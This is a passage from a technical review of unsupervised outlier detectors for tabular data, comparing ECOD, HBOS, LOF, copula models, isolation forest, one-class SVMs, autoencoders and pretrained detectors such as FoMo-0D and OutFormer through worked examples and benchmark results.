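The contributions in the plot don't always add up to the score from the published formula. For each feature, Li and colleagues plot the larger tail term, which is 0.916 for both features of q. These add up to 1.833, which is PyOD's score, but the published formula gives 1.273. An operator who wants explanations that match the scores should therefore use PyOD's formula.

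PyOD's plotting function works only for records in the reference data. To explain a new input, the operator has to read each feature's contribution from the table the detector stores after scoring.

### Values between two groups

An outlier can also lie in the middle of a feature's range. Suppose a building's power meter gives 50 night readings between 8 and 12 kilowatts, 50 day readings between 38 and 42, and one reading of 28. Half of the other readings lie on each side of 28, so both of its shares are 51/101. It scores 0.68, the lowest score in the table, although every other reading is at least 10 kilowatts away. HBOS could easily catch it if the bins were narrow enough to leave the reading alone in its bin. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they did not design ECOD for distributions with several peaks.

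In *DIP-ECOD*, Yang, Miller and Martinez-del-Rincon split such features before scoring them. They first apply Hartigan's dip test, which measures the largest gap between the ECDF and the closest CDF of a single-peaked distribution. If the gap is too large to be due to chance, they use SkinnyDip to find the range around each peak, split the feature halfway between neighbouring ranges, and run ECOD on each part separately.

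If the ranges in the power example are 9 to 11 and 39 to 41, the split is at 25. The reading of 28 then belongs with the 50 day readings and is the lowest of the 51, so its left share is 1/51 and its contribution rises from 0.68 to 3.9.

Splitting also has drawbacks. Each part has its own two tails, so ordinary readings at the inner edges of the groups, such as 12 and 38, also get higher scores. A feature can contribute at most the logarithm of the number of records in its part, so the maximum is lower for small groups. If a group of similar outliers is large enough to count as its own peak, the outliers in the middle of it will look ordinary.

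Dip-ECOD also adds a setting, the significance level of the dip test, which Yang and colleagues fix at 0.001. (Their printed formula for the p-value must be wrong, because it rises with the evidence for several peaks when a p-value should fall.)

Yang and colleagues tested the method on nine public data sets, where it raised the mean AUROC from 0.761 to 0.791. The AUROC did not change on the four data sets they class as single-peaked, and it rose on the other five.

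| Data set | ECOD | Dip-ECOD | Isolation forest | HBOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 0.852 | 0.855 | 0.641 | 0.700 |
| Optdigits | 0.584 | 0.734 | 0.472 | 0.483 |
| Pima | 0.602 | 0.626 | 0.553 | 0.532 |
| Satimage-2 | 0.965 | 0.988 | 0.925 | 0.849 |
| Satellite | 0.564 | 0.632 | 0.695 | 0.686 |

More than half of the total gain comes from optdigits. On satellite, both isolation forest and HBOS still did better than Dip-ECOD.

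The size of the improvement is uncertain because the baseline scores differ from those in the ECOD paper. Li and colleagues reported 0.733 for plain ECOD on optdigits, almost the same as Dip-ECOD's 0.734, and 0.661 on satellite, higher than Dip-ECOD's 0.632. Over all nine data sets, their scores for plain ECOD average 0.805, above Dip-ECOD's 0.791. On arrhythmia, isolation forest scored 0.802 in Li and colleagues' tests and 0.641 in Yang and colleagues' tests. Both studies used 60% of the data for training, so training set size does not explain the gap.

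Dip-ECOD also did better than ECOD on artificial data with two bell-shaped groups, except when the groups were close together. This test favours Dip-ECOD because, when the groups were well separated, Yang and colleagues labelled the lowest and highest 5% of each group as outliers, and Dip-ECOD gives high scores to those values.

They also applied it to 743 code changes made by one developer at a company over five years, and flagged the top seven. An expert engineer confirmed three of them as anomalies that the company had not noticed. The highest-scoring change came at 3:11 on a Thursday morning, far outside the developer's usual hours of nine to five.

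## What is lost by treating features as independent

LOF ranks q first among the ten points. HBOS and the published ECOD formula rank it last, and PyOD's version of ECOD ranks it only slightly higher.

| Detector | Score of q | Highest score on the diagonal | Rank of q |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOF (k = 2) | 1.70 | 1.25 | 1st |
| HBOS (three bins) | 0 | 0.575 | 10th |
| ECOD, published formula | 1.273 | 4.605 | 10th |
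| ECOD, PyOD | 1.833 | 4.605 | 7th |

Suppose a shop records the left and right shoe sizes in each box. LOF computes distances from both sizes at once, so a mismatched box lies away from the line of matching ones. HBOS and ECOD score each size separately and add the scores. This is correct only if the features are independent, meaning that knowing one value doesn't help to predict the others. The shoe sizes aren't independent, because the left size is normally enough to predict the right one.

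### Why changing the settings does not help

If a clerk empties the nine matching boxes and refills them at random, with one left shoe and one right shoe in each, the shop still has the same left and right shoes. Every histogram, ECDF and skewness value therefore stays the same, so HBOS and ECOD each fit the same model. A box with a size 3 left shoe and a size 7 right shoe was a mistake before the mix-up and is ordinary after it, but HBOS and ECOD give it the same score both times.

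HBOS and PyOD's ECOD add one term per feature, so a box's score is g(left) + h(right), where g and h can be any functions. The matching boxes (3, 3) and (7, 7) have a combined score of g(3) + h(3) + g(7) + h(7). The mismatched boxes (3, 7) and (7, 3) have the same combined score, so they cannot both score higher than both matching boxes. Changing the bins or weighting the features changes g and h, but the two totals remain equal.

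Even with narrow bins, a histogram method scores each shoe's size separately, so it cannot detect a mismatch. If the reference data contained only the nine matching pairs, all in whole sizes, a fine histogram would give q a high score because no reference shoe has size 3.5 or 6.5. A matching pair of 3.5s would score just as high.

### The missing factor

Any joint density of continuous features is the product of their separate densities and one further factor. Pearson, Zanello and colleagues (2026), in *Localized Anomaly Detection via Differentiable D-vine Copulas*, write it as

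f(x₁, …, x_d) = c(F₁(x₁), …, F_d(x_d)) × f₁(x₁) × … × f_d(x_d),

where fᵢ is the density of feature i alone and Fᵢ is its cumulative distribution function. The factor c is the copula density. To define it, replace each value with uᵢ = Fᵢ(xᵢ), the share of the distribution at or below it, so that a median becomes 0.5. Each uᵢ then has a uniform distribution between 0 and 1, and c is the joint density of u₁, …, u_d. If the features are independent, c is 1 everywhere. Where c is above 1, a combination is more common than independence implies, and where c is below 1, it is rarer.

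HBOS estimates the joint density as the product of the separate feature densities. This omits the factor c, the ratio of the true joint density to that product, so the logarithmic HBOS score lacks the term −log c.

ECOD, like COPOD, makes a related error by replacing the copula C, the cumulative form of c, with a product of tail probabilities. Correcting this might still not reveal an unusual combination of feature values, because a tail probability covers a whole region, not just the area around a point.

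Li and colleagues suggest, as future work, computing a joint ECDF for each block of highly correlated features. This would not find q among the ten points. Four boxes hold a left shoe no larger than 3.5 and a right shoe no larger than 6.5, so the joint left share of q is 0.4. Its joint right share is also 0.4. Six of the nine matching pairs have a share of 0.3 or less in one of these tails, so they would still look more extreme than q.

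### Two features with a correlation of 0.9

Mahalanobis distance measures how far a point lies from the mean, taking into account how much the features vary and how they vary together. Its square is (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ), where μ is the mean and Σ is the covariance matrix, which holds each feature's variance and each pair's covariance. For two features with mean 0, standard deviation 1 and correlation ρ, this becomes

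(x₁² − 2ρx₁x₂ + x₂²) / (1 − ρ²).

Suppose both features are standard normal and their correlation ρ is 0.9. The point (1.5, 1.5) fits this correlation because both values are moderately high, while (1.5, −1.5) does not because one is high and the other is low. Treating the features as independent sets ρ to 0 and gives both points the same squared distance from the mean, 1.5² + 1.5² = 4.5.

| Point | Squared distance if independent | Actual squared Mahalanobis distance | Share of records at least as far away |
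|---|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1.5) | 4.5 | 2.37 | 31% |
| (1.5, −1.5) | 4.5 | 45 | about 1 in 6 billion |

The ordinary point (1.5, 1.5) and the broken combination (1.5, −1.5) are equally far from the center, and if the features were independent, about 10% of records would be at least that far out. The copula density, which is the true joint density divided by the density under independence, is 6.7 at the ordinary point and about 4 billionths at the broken combination. Assuming independence therefore underestimates the density of the ordinary point by a factor of nearly seven and overestimates that of the broken combination by a factor of about 270 million.

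Mahalanobis distance also finds q. Of the ten points, q has the highest squared distance, 8.1, and the ends of the line have the next highest, 2.5. The method works well here because the ordinary points lie along one straight line. If they formed two groups, a point halfway between the groups could lie at the mean and get a distance of 0.

### Counting the same evidence ten times

Correlation can also make an ordinary record look far more unusual than it is. Suppose ten columns are copies of one temperature reading, and a record's temperature has a tail probability of 0.05. One column would add −ln(0.05), or about 3, to an ECOD sum. Ten columns add about 30, as if ten unrelated measurements had all been unusual. The product of the ten probabilities is about one in ten trillion, although one record in 20 has a temperature at least this extreme.

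Treating features as independent can cause many false alarms. Suppose a detector adds up the right-tail terms of 20 continuous features. If the features are independent, ordinary records have a mean score of 20 and a standard deviation of 4.5, and a threshold three standard deviations above the mean flags about 0.5% of ordinary records. If ten of the features are copies of one another, the mean is still 20, but the same threshold flags about 10%.

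An operator can restore the intended false-alarm rate by setting the threshold from actual scores on reference data, but the ranking would still be poor. A one-in-10,000 value in one of the other features adds only 9.2 to the score, while a one-in-20 temperature adds 30.

### Why the assumption is still useful

Estimating features separately takes much less data than estimating them jointly. With ten bins per feature, separate histograms for ten features have 100 bins in total, but a joint histogram would have 10 billion. Even a million records would leave at least 99.99% of those bins empty. Li and colleagues justify assuming independence in ECOD similarly, noting that a joint ECDF approaches the true distribution more slowly as the number of features grows.

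Separate scoring also keeps the speed and the readable explanations of HBOS and ECOD, and a program can divide the features among several processors.

A detector that treats features as independent can rank records well even if its probabilities are wrong. If most outliers have an extreme value in at least one feature, it can still rank them near the top. Goldstein and Dengel acknowledge that HBOS cannot model dependencies between features, and compare it to naive Bayes, a classifier that also assumes independence.

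Some evidence suggests that outliers in public data sets are often of this kind. *Benchmarking Unsupervised Outlier Detection with Realistic Synthetic Data* (Steinbuss and Böhm, 2020) compared detectors on 19 real data sets and on synthetic data modelled on them. The detectors ranked similarly on the real data and on synthetic data whose outliers were scattered evenly over the whole range. Most outliers generated this way are global anomalies. The ranking was different when the outliers broke only the relation between features. However, most benchmark outliers come from classification data in which researchers labelled one class as outliers. A monitor may need to detect different problems, such as two sensors whose readings no longer match.

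### Removing and combining features

The quickest way to fix double counting is to compute the correlation between every pair of features in the reference data and keep one feature from each highly correlated group. With 100 features, checking all 4,950 pairs takes little time.

Dropping correlated features makes broken combinations even harder to find. In the ten-point data set, left and right shoe sizes have a correlation of 0.93, so an operator might drop one as redundant. That would remove the only evidence that q is an outlier.

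An operator who knows how two features should relate can add that relation as a feature. Here the obvious choice is the left size minus the right size, which is −3 for q and 0 for every other box. With three bins per feature, the difference adds ln 9, or 2.20, to q's HBOS score and nothing to the others, so q moves from last place to first. Under the published ECOD formula, q moves only to third, behind the two ends of the line, because the lowest of ten values can add at most ln 10, or 2.30. However, the operator has to think of the relation beforehand.

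### Whitening

Whitening replaces the features with uncorrelated ones that each have a variance of 1. It subtracts the mean, rotates the data onto the directions in which they vary most and least, and divides by the standard deviation in each direction. For the two features with a correlation of 0.9, the new features are (x₁ + x₂)/√3.8 and (x₁ − x₂)/√0.2. The point (1.5, −1.5) becomes (0, 6.71), so a per-feature score will flag it. The squares of the new features add up to 45, the squared Mahalanobis distance.

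If the original features are jointly normal, the whitened ones are independent. Otherwise, they may still be closely related despite being uncorrelated. A building may use a lot of power for heating on cold days and for cooling on hot days, but little on mild days. If the pattern is symmetrical, temperature and power use have a correlation of 0. Whitening then only rescales them, and a mild day with high power use remains a combination of two ordinary values.

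Whitening d features requires a covariance matrix with d² entries, and the time to invert it grows roughly with d³. Outliers in the reference data can distort the matrix and mask outliers. Explanations also become harder to read because each whitened feature mixes several of the original ones.

Whitening can also exaggerate trivial differences between nearly identical features. If two columns record the same temperature and differ only by rounding, whitening scales the rounding differences up to a variance of 1, which gives them as much weight as the temperature itself. Dropping directions with very little variation avoids this, but it would also hide mismatched shoes, which differ from matching ones in such a direction. If the reference data contained only the nine matching pairs, the variance in that direction would be 0 and whitening would require dividing by zero.

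### Histograms for pairs of features

*Extended Histogram-based Outlier Score (EHBOS)* keeps the histograms of HBOS and adds a two-dimensional one for every pair of features. A record scores high on a pair if few reference records fall in the same histogram cell. The method normalises the one-feature and two-feature scores, then averages them.

With three bins per feature, q is alone in its cell, while each matching pair shares a cell with two others. The two-dimensional part therefore gives q a score of ln 3 (about 1.10) and all the others 0. But if the program scales each part to run from 0 to 1 before averaging, q only ties with (4, 4), (5, 5) and (6, 6), because HBOS gives those three its highest score.

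The paper compares the two methods on 17 public data sets. EHBOS had a higher AUROC on ten, a lower one on six and the same on one. The losses were large enough to reduce the mean AUROC slightly, from 0.785 to 0.779.

| Data set | Features | HBOS | EHBOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glass | 9 | 0.700 | 0.852 |
| Vowels | 12 | 0.681 | 0.740 |
| Cardio | 21 | 0.851 | 0.904 |
| Lympho | 18 | 1.000 | 0.856 |
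| Mnist | 100 | 0.614 | 0.465 |
| Optdigits | 64 | 0.828 | 0.627 |

The paper does not explain the losses. One possible cause is that ten bins per feature give 100 cells per pair, so the counts are smaller and noisier, especially in Lympho, which has only 148 records. Mnist has 4,950 pairs of features, many of which may add noise without helping to separate the outliers.

Scoring features in pairs also misses relations that involve three or more features. Suppose a machine has three switches, an even number of them are always on, and the four permitted settings are equally common. For any two switches, each combination of on and off then occurs in a quarter of the records. Turning all three switches on breaks the rule, but EHBOS gives this setting the same score as the permitted ones.

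### Copula models

A copula model estimates the missing factor c directly. Pearson and colleagues use a D-vine, which builds c from copulas for two features at a time. For three features, it multiplies a copula for features 1 and 2, one for features 2 and 3, and one for features 1 and 3 given the value of feature 2. The last copula lets the model represent some relations that pairwise histograms miss.

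A D-vine needs d(d − 1)/2 of these pair copulas, and the program has to choose a type for each. With five features and the six types that Pearson and colleagues allow, a single ordering of the features has about 60 million combinations of types. Their program keeps up to eight promising combinations as it works through the model.

One test of a pair-copula model used four months of hourly water levels from four sensors in an Italian sewer network. The levels normally followed the same daily pattern and rose together when it rained. One sensor then stopped following the others, although its readings stayed within the ordinary range. Of 335 anomalous test records, the model correctly labelled 273, wrongly labelled 32 as ordinary and left 30 undecided. It wrongly labelled 21 of 256 ordinary records as anomalous. The pair copulas linking the faulty sensor to its neighbours had high scores, so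 an engineer could tell where to look.

These results required labelled anomalies to fit the model and calibrate its decisions, so the method is not unsupervised in this form. Its score also uses only the copula part of the density and omits the density of each individual feature. A reading that is extreme but consistent with the other sensors may therefore score low. This is useful during a storm, when all the levels should rise, but the detector may also need a per-feature score to catch global anomalies.

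Computing time limits vine copulas to fairly small numbers of features. Steinbuss and Böhm excluded two data sets, with 53 and 166 features, to keep the run time reasonable. *Copula-based anomaly scoring and localization for large-scale, high-dimensional continuous data* (2019) uses a truncated vine, which models only some of the dependencies. A model that links d features in a tree needs only d − 1 pairs, or 99 instead of 4,950 for 100 features, but it can miss relations outside the tree.

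### Predicting each feature from the others

Another approach is to predict each feature from the rest and treat large errors as signs of an anomaly. With a correlation of 0.9, the prediction for the second feature is 0.9 times the first, and the prediction error has a standard deviation of 0.44. At (1.5, −1.5), the prediction is 1.35 and the error is 6.5 standard deviations. At (1.5, 1.5), the error is only 0.3 standard deviations.

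*uLEAD-TabPFN* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) first combines the original features into at most 100 new ones. TabPFN, a neural network pretrained on many artificial tables, then predicts each new feature from the others, using up to 500 normal records as examples. A small additional network estimates how large the prediction error usually is for similar inputs. The score is the average of the squared errors, each divided by its expected variance, so an error counts for more where predictions are usually accurate.

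They trained on normal records only and tested on the 57 data sets in ADBench. The table gives the mean AUROC.

| Number of features | Data sets | uLEAD-TabPFN | Distance to nearest neighbours | LOF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 20 | 24 | 0.855 | 0.895 | 0.862 |
| 21 to 100 | 18 | 0.801 | 0.779 | 0.746 |
| More than 100 | 15 | 0.740 | 0.706 | 0.711 |
| All | 57 | 0.808 | 0.809 | 0.785 |

Overall, the method did no better than the plain nearest-neighbour distance, which also uses all the features together. It helped most on particular data sets. On Wilt, which contains satellite measurements of diseased trees and other land cover, it reached 0.975, while most other detectors stayed below 0.75. (Pearson and colleagues also chose Wilt for their copula model, because the diseased trees show a different relation between features.)

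The step that combines the features accounts for much of the performance. Without it, the mean AUROC on data sets with up to 100 features fell from 0.832 to 0.720, and the result on Wilt fell to 0.47, slightly worse than chance. Unlike whitening, this step can make the features more strongly correlated, which makes them easier to predict. On Wilt, the average absolute correlation rose from 0.24 to 0.53. Predicting the original columns from one another may therefore not work as well.

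Scoring an input also requires a separate prediction for every new feature. Lu and colleagues found prediction from the original features too computationally demanding to test above 100 features. A large error does not always identify the faulty value. In box q, each shoe is a poor match for the other, but their sizes don't show which one is in the wrong box.

### Testing a detector by shuffling columns

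An operator can check whether a detector responds to relations between features without having any labelled anomalies:

1. Set aside some ordinary records that the detector was not fitted on. LOF, for example, scores its own reference records differently from new ones.
2. Make a copy and shuffle each column separately. Each column keeps exactly the same values, but most of the relations between columns disappear.
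3. Score the original and shuffled records as two separate batches, without refitting the detector.
4. Compare the mean scores, and compute the AUROC with the shuffled records as the outliers.

For HBOS and PyOD's ECOD, the two means are identical because both batches contain the same values in each column. The AUROC may still differ from 0.5, because shuffling changes how often high contributions occur together. With two normal features and a correlation of 0.9, adding the squared values as if they were independent gives an AUROC of 0.56. So an AUROC slightly above 0.5 is not evidence that a detector uses relations between features.

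An operator should not expect an AUROC of 1 either. In the same example, Mahalanobis distance with the correct correlation reaches only 0.76, because many shuffled records happen to have ordinary combinations of feature values.

Steinbuss and Böhm ran a more elaborate version of this test. They fitted a vine copula to ordinary records and generated outliers from the same model with all dependence removed. Han and colleagues generate the dependency anomalies in ADBench in much the same way. LOF with k = 5 detected these outliers best, while LOF with k = 100, isolation forest and a nearest-neighbour detector with k = 100 did little better than chance. A detector that uses all the features together can still miss such outliers if its neighbourhoods are too large, just as LOF ranked q first at k = 2 but eighth at k = 3.

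If the scores barely change, the features may be unrelated, and the independence assumption then does no harm. To find out, the operator can train a classifier to tell original records from records with each column shuffled separately, then test it on held-out records. If the classifier does better than chance, the features are related in ways the detector ignores. Repeating the test with only one column shuffled at a time shows which features are involved.

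## Trees, boundaries, reconstruction and pretrained detectors

LOF finds q but requires a neighbour search, while HBOS and ECOD are fast but miss q. Other detectors use different signs of an outlier, such as how quickly random splits isolate a record or how poorly a model reconstructs it.

### Isolation forest

Liu, Ting and Zhou introduced isolation forest in 2008. It usually builds 100 random trees, each from a random sample of 256 records from the reference data. To grow a tree, the program picks a random feature and a random split value between that feature's lowest and highest values in the sample. Records below the value go to one branch and the rest to the other, and the program splits each branch in the same way. An outlier tends to end up alone after few splits, because a wide gap often separates it from the other records.

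The path length h(x) is the number of splits it takes to isolate x. The score is

s(x) = 2^(−E[h(x)] / c(n)),

where E[h(x)] is the average path length over all trees and n is the number of records in each sample. The divisor c(n) = 2H(n − 1) − 2(n − 1)/n, with H(i) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/i, is the average path length for n evenly spaced values. A record with an average path therefore scores 0.5, and shorter paths bring the score closer to 1.

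Six temperature readings are 8, 9, 10, 11, 12 and a faulty 100. The gap between 12 and 100 covers 88 of the 92 degrees in the range, so the first split isolates 100 96% of the time. On average, isolating 100 takes 1.04 splits and isolating 10 takes 3.98. With c(6) = 2.9, the score is 0.78 for 100 and 0.39 for 10.

Isolation forest does less well on the ten points. If every tree uses all ten and splits until each point is alone, q has an average path of 4.20 and a score of 0.47, while the ends of the line have an average path of 2.79 and a score of 0.61. q scores lower because each split uses only one feature, and q lies well inside the range of both features. The trees can respond weakly to combinations of features, because later splits apply only within one branch. In *From Zero to Hero*, Ding, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on artificial data whose outliers broke the relations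 between features. Isolation forest had a mean AUROC of 0.677, compared with 0.849 for the nearest-neighbour distance.

Splitting on one feature at a time also distorts the scores in empty regions. Suppose the reference data forms two clusters, around (0, 10) and (10, 0). The corners (0, 0) and (10, 10) are empty, but each shares its first value with one cluster and its second with the other. Isolation forest therefore tends to give them lower outlier scores than other points equally far from the data. The extended isolation forest avoids this by splitting along randomly sloped lines, which combine several features. A line parallel to the diagonal could isolate q in one step. However, the features then need a common scale, which the standard version does not require.

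Isolation forest's small samples reduce masking. If 27 of 7,000 reference records are near-identical anomalies, as may have happened in the http data set, a sample of 256 contains about one of them on average, so they seldom hide one another. In the tests reported in *In-Context Density Estimation for Tabular Data*, isolation forest ranked in the middle with clean reference data but among the best methods with contaminated data.

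Scoring is fast because the usual depth limit for a sample of 256 is eight splits, so 100 trees need at most 800 comparisons per input, however large the reference set is. But all split values lie within the reference range, so a value just outside that range gets the same score as one far outside it, as in ECOD.

### One-class support vector machines

A one-class support vector machine (SVM) fits a boundary around most of the reference data. It measures the similarity of two records with a kernel, usually K(x, y) = exp(−γ‖x − y‖²), which is 1 for identical records and falls towards 0 as the distance grows. The outlier score is

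ρ − (α₁K(x₁, x) + … + αₙK(xₙ, x)),

where the fitting procedure chooses the offset ρ and the weights αᵢ. A positive score means that x lies outside the boundary. The reference records with weights above 0 are the support vectors, and only they affect the score.

The parameter ν (nu), between 0 and 1, sets the maximum share of reference records that can lie outside the boundary and the minimum share that are support vectors. With 1,000 records and ν = 0.05, at most 50 lie outside and at least 50 are support vectors. scikit-learn's default of 0.5 allows half of the reference data to fall outside, so an operator who uses the boundary itself as the alarm threshold should choose a much lower value.

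The kernel setting γ can matter just as much. If ν is 1, all the weights are equal and the ranking depends only on each record's total similarity to the reference data. On the ten points, γ = 0.5 makes only close neighbours count, and q ranks first. With γ = 0.02, distant points count too, and q drops to seventh because it is near the middle of the data.

One-class SVMs also become slow on large data sets. Fitting compares records in pairs, so the work grows at least with the square of the number of records. Scoring an input takes one kernel computation per support vector. With a million reference records and ν = 0.05, that is at least 50,000 computations per input.

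### Principal components

Principal component analysis (PCA) scores a record by its reconstruction error, using straight lines and flat surfaces to compress it. It finds the m directions in which the reference data varies most and projects each record onto them. If μ is the mean and the columns of V are these directions, the error is

‖x − μ − VVᵀ(x − μ)‖.

For the ten points, the main direction is parallel to the diagonal. With m = 1, q has an error of 1.91 and every other point has an error of 0.21, so PCA ranks q first. The projection moves q to (4.85, 5.15), an almost matching pair, which changes the value for each shoe by 1.35.

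PCA misses outliers that fit the usual pattern but lie far from the mean. A new box with two shoes of size 100 also has an error of 0.21, because it lies along the same direction. Also measuring the distance from the mean along the retained directions would catch it.

Kar, Bordoloi and colleagues (2026), in *Anomaly Detection via Mean Shift Density Enhancement*, found that neighbour-based detectors were particularly good at detecting local anomalies, while methods based on projection and variance identified clustered anomalies more reliably. Their detector moves each record in small steps towards a weighted average of its neighbours and uses the total distance moved as the anomaly score. Like a reconstruction error, this score measures how much a record would have to change to look ordinary.

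### Why autoencoders can rebuild outliers

An autoencoder compresses each input with a neural network whose narrow middle layer holds only m numbers. Unlike PCA, it can learn curved relations between features. For the building that needs power for both heating and cooling, it can learn the U-shaped relation between temperature and power use, so a mild day with high power use should have a large reconstruction error.

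However, training makes the network rebuild the reference data well without ensuring that it rebuilds other records badly. The simplest case is PCA with m = 2, which rebuilds all ten points perfectly, including q, so every score is 0. An autoencoder with a wide middle layer can likewise learn to copy any input. Even one with a narrow middle layer may rebuild outliers well if they continue the usual pattern, and a large network can memorise outliers in the reference data.

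If the middle layer is too narrow, ordinary records have large errors as well. Klüttermann, Katzke and Müller (2025), in *Unsupervised Surrogate Anomaly Detection*, point out that the layer's width is hard to choose without labelled anomalies. Training can also get stuck on a network that outputs the average record for every input. The score is then the distance from the mean, which makes the ends of the diagonal look far more unusual than q.

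### Deep SVDD, diffusion and DEAN

Deep SVDD trains a network to map all the reference records close to one fixed point and scores a new input by how far from that point the network maps it. The network could learn to ignore its input and map everything to that point, so the method removes the constant terms from every layer. According to Klüttermann and colleagues, removing them also limits the patterns the network can learn.

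Diffusion models learn from data with random noise added in steps. The detector DTE estimates how many steps of noise would explain an input, assuming that outliers look like ordinary records with a lot of noise added. *MACRODATA* (Ding, Klüttermann and colleagues, 2026) shows that one version, which needs no neural network, ranks records exactly as the average squared distance to their k nearest neighbours does. The strong benchmark results of this version are therefore further evidence for the older nearest-neighbour method.

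*MACRODATA* compares 14 detectors on 2,446 data sets, averaging results over several settings for each detector that needs them. Most deep detectors did worse than LOF and the nearest-neighbour distance, and the best deep detector, the neural version of DTE, was about level with LOF. Ding, Klüttermann and colleagues attribute this largely to the deep detectors' sensitivity to their settings.

DEAN, which Klüttermann and colleagues proposed in 2025, tries to reduce this dependence by combining many small networks. Each network learns to output 1 for every reference record. Its contribution to the score of an input x is |f(x) − m| raised to a chosen power, where f(x) is the network's output for x and m is its average output on the reference data. A single network may learn only one relation between the features, so DEAN averages the contributions of many. On wide tables, each network uses a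 random subset of the features. A network that outputs 1 for everything adds 0 to every score, so it does little harm.

Klüttermann and colleagues report that DEAN came close to the best of 19 competitors on 121 data sets and outperformed the other detectors of its type, including autoencoders and Deep SVDD. All the detectors had clean reference data, so the comparison does not show how well DEAN works when that data is contaminated.

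### Learning to detect outliers from artificial tables

All these detectors need fitting to each new table, and most need settings that are hard to choose without labels. A pretrained detector needs neither. Shen, Wen and Akoglu (2024), in *FoMo-0D*, trained a network entirely on artificial tables, which they made as follows:

1. Choose a random mixture of up to five bell-shaped clusters, with up to 100 features.
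2. Draw 5,000 inliers from the central 90% of this mixture.
3. Multiply the clusters' variances by five in a random subset of the features, and draw 5,000 outliers that fall outside the central 90% of the original mixture.
4. Give the network at least 500 of the inliers as reference data, and train it to classify other inliers and an equal number of outliers.

The correct label for a point changes from table to table. For example, the point (3, 3) may lie in the middle of a cluster in one table and far from every cluster in the next. To do well, the network must compare each point with the reference records, and it learns a general way of doing so over 1.6 million training tables. The program that generates the tables also supplies the labels, so nobody has to label real anomalies.

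In theory, a network trained this way approximates

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, φ) p(φ | D) dφ,

where y is the label of input x, D is the reference data and φ is one possible recipe for generating a table. The formula averages the answers under all recipes and gives more weight to those that fit the reference data better.

An operator gives the detector a real reference table and the new inputs. The network's weights stay fixed. For each input, the network computes how much attention to give each reference record. This is similar to a nearest-neighbour detector, but with learned weights instead of a fixed k. Training took about 25 hours on one graphics processor, and a new table requires no retraining.

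What the FoMo-0D network can detect depends on the artificial outliers in its training data. *From Zero to Hero* shows this by training the network on one kind of dataset at a time. The table gives the mean AUROC on new artificial data.

| Detector | Outliers that break relations between features | Outliers from widened clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained on broken relations | 0.994 | 0.748 |
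| Network trained on widened clusters | 0.862 | 0.941 |
| Distance to nearest neighbours | 0.849 | 0.864 |

Simply mixing several kinds of table in training lowered the mean AUROC on the real data sets in ADBench from 0.920 to 0.898. The tables with the largest errors dominated training, and the network learned the clusters less well. OutFormer, the successor to FoMo-0D, therefore adjusts the mixture during training to favour the kinds of table on which the network makes confident predictions that are right for some points and wrong for others. This raised the AUROC to 0.926.

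### How well pretrained detectors work

Shen and colleagues compared FoMo-0D with 26 detectors on the 57 data sets in ADBench. FoMo-0D did not differ significantly from the second-best detector, the nearest-neighbour distance (p = 0.106). This does not show that the two are equally good, and the nearest-neighbour distance had the better average rank. FoMo-0D compared more favourably on the 42 data sets with no more than 100 features, the range used in training.

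OutFormer did better. On ADBench, it was not significantly better than the nearest-neighbour distance (p = 0.06) or a detector based on TabPFN (p = 0.12) at the usual 0.05 threshold, although *From Zero to Hero*, which reports these p-values, describes it as significantly better than all its rivals. On more than 1,500 real data sets, OutFormer had a higher AUROC than the nearest-neighbour distance on 45%, a lower one on 41% and the same on 14%. It was significantly better than every rival on the area under the precision-recall curve.

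It also led on this measure across the 2,446 data sets in *MACRODATA*, where the best classical method was an ensemble of Gaussian mixtures. This result is not independent confirmation, because the two papers share several authors and 800 of the data sets are artificial, of the same kinds that OutFormer trained on.

ICED, the August 2026 model in *In-Context Density Estimation for Tabular Data*, learns to estimate how dense the reference data is around a point, rather than learning labels. It trains on artificial tables generated from formulas that give the exact density at every point, including heavy-tailed distributions and curved shapes. The network only has to get the densities right up to a constant, because a constant does not affect the ranking.

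The paper compares 26 methods on 46 ADBench data sets, using both clean and contaminated reference data. TACTIC, another pretrained detector, has one version for clean data and one for contaminated data.

| Detector | Clean reference data | Contaminated reference data |
|---|---|---|
| ICED | 0.883 | 0.767 |
| TACTIC, trained with clean reference data | 0.887 | 0.707 |
| TACTIC, trained with contaminated reference data | 0.850 | 0.787 |
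| Distance to nearest neighbours | 0.871 | 0.700 |

ICED ranked third in both tests, and no other method made the top three in both. Each version of TACTIC did better than ICED in the condition it was trained for and worse in the other. An operator who doesn't know how clean the reference data is may therefore prefer ICED, although these results come from its developers.

### Limits on rows, features and time

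FoMo-0D and OutFormer were trained on tables with at most 5,000 reference records and 100 features. ICED was trained on tables with 200 to 2,000 reference records and 2 to 50 features. The ten-point data set is too small for any of them.

For larger tables, OutFormer scores each input against 50 random samples of the records and features and averages the results. These samples can miss rare but legitimate records. If a group has 100 of a million reference records, only about 39% of samples of 5,000 records contain any of its members. In the other samples, a new input from the group may look like an outlier.

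Skipping the fitting step saves time only if there are few inputs to score. On the largest ADBench data set, FoMo-0D took 7.7 milliseconds per input. The nearest-neighbour detector took 1.4 seconds to fit and then 0.17 milliseconds per input, so it was faster overall after about 190 inputs. A monitor that fits once and then runs for months would use less computing time with the nearest-neighbour detector. ICED also needs more computation per pass as the amount of reference data grows.

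None of the three networks trained mainly on categorical features. OutFormer's training tables had no categorical features, but it still did better than isolation forest on five of seven data sets with many of them. Unlike HBOS and ECOD, the networks return a score without showing which features caused it.

### The families side by side

The table also includes the copula models and the detectors that predict each feature from the others, such as uLEAD-TabPFN.

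| Family | What it assumes about outliers | Main settings | Work for each new input | Explanation it offers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour distance | They are far from other records | k, feature scales | Search for the nearest reference records | The nearest records |
| LOF | Their surroundings are sparser than their neighbours' | k, feature scales | The same search, plus stored densities | The neighbours and their densities |
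| HBOS | They have rare values in single features | Number and type of bins | One bin per feature | Contribution of each feature |
| ECOD | They have extreme values in single features | None for the score | One sorted search per feature, if the software stores the sorted values | Contribution of each feature |
| Copula models | They break relations between features | Types of pair copula | One computation per modelled pair | The pairs that do not fit |
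| Feature prediction | Other features predict their values badly | Prediction model | One prediction per feature | Error for each feature |
| Isolation forest | A few random splits isolate them | Number of trees, sample size | A short path through each tree | Roughly, the features in the shortest paths |
| One-class SVM | They lie outside a boundary around most of the data | ν, γ, feature scales | One similarity per support vector | None directly |
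| PCA and autoencoders | They do not compress well | Number of components or network design | One projection or network pass | Error for each feature |
| Deep SVDD and DEAN | They break a pattern that a network has learned | Network design and training | One pass per network | None directly |
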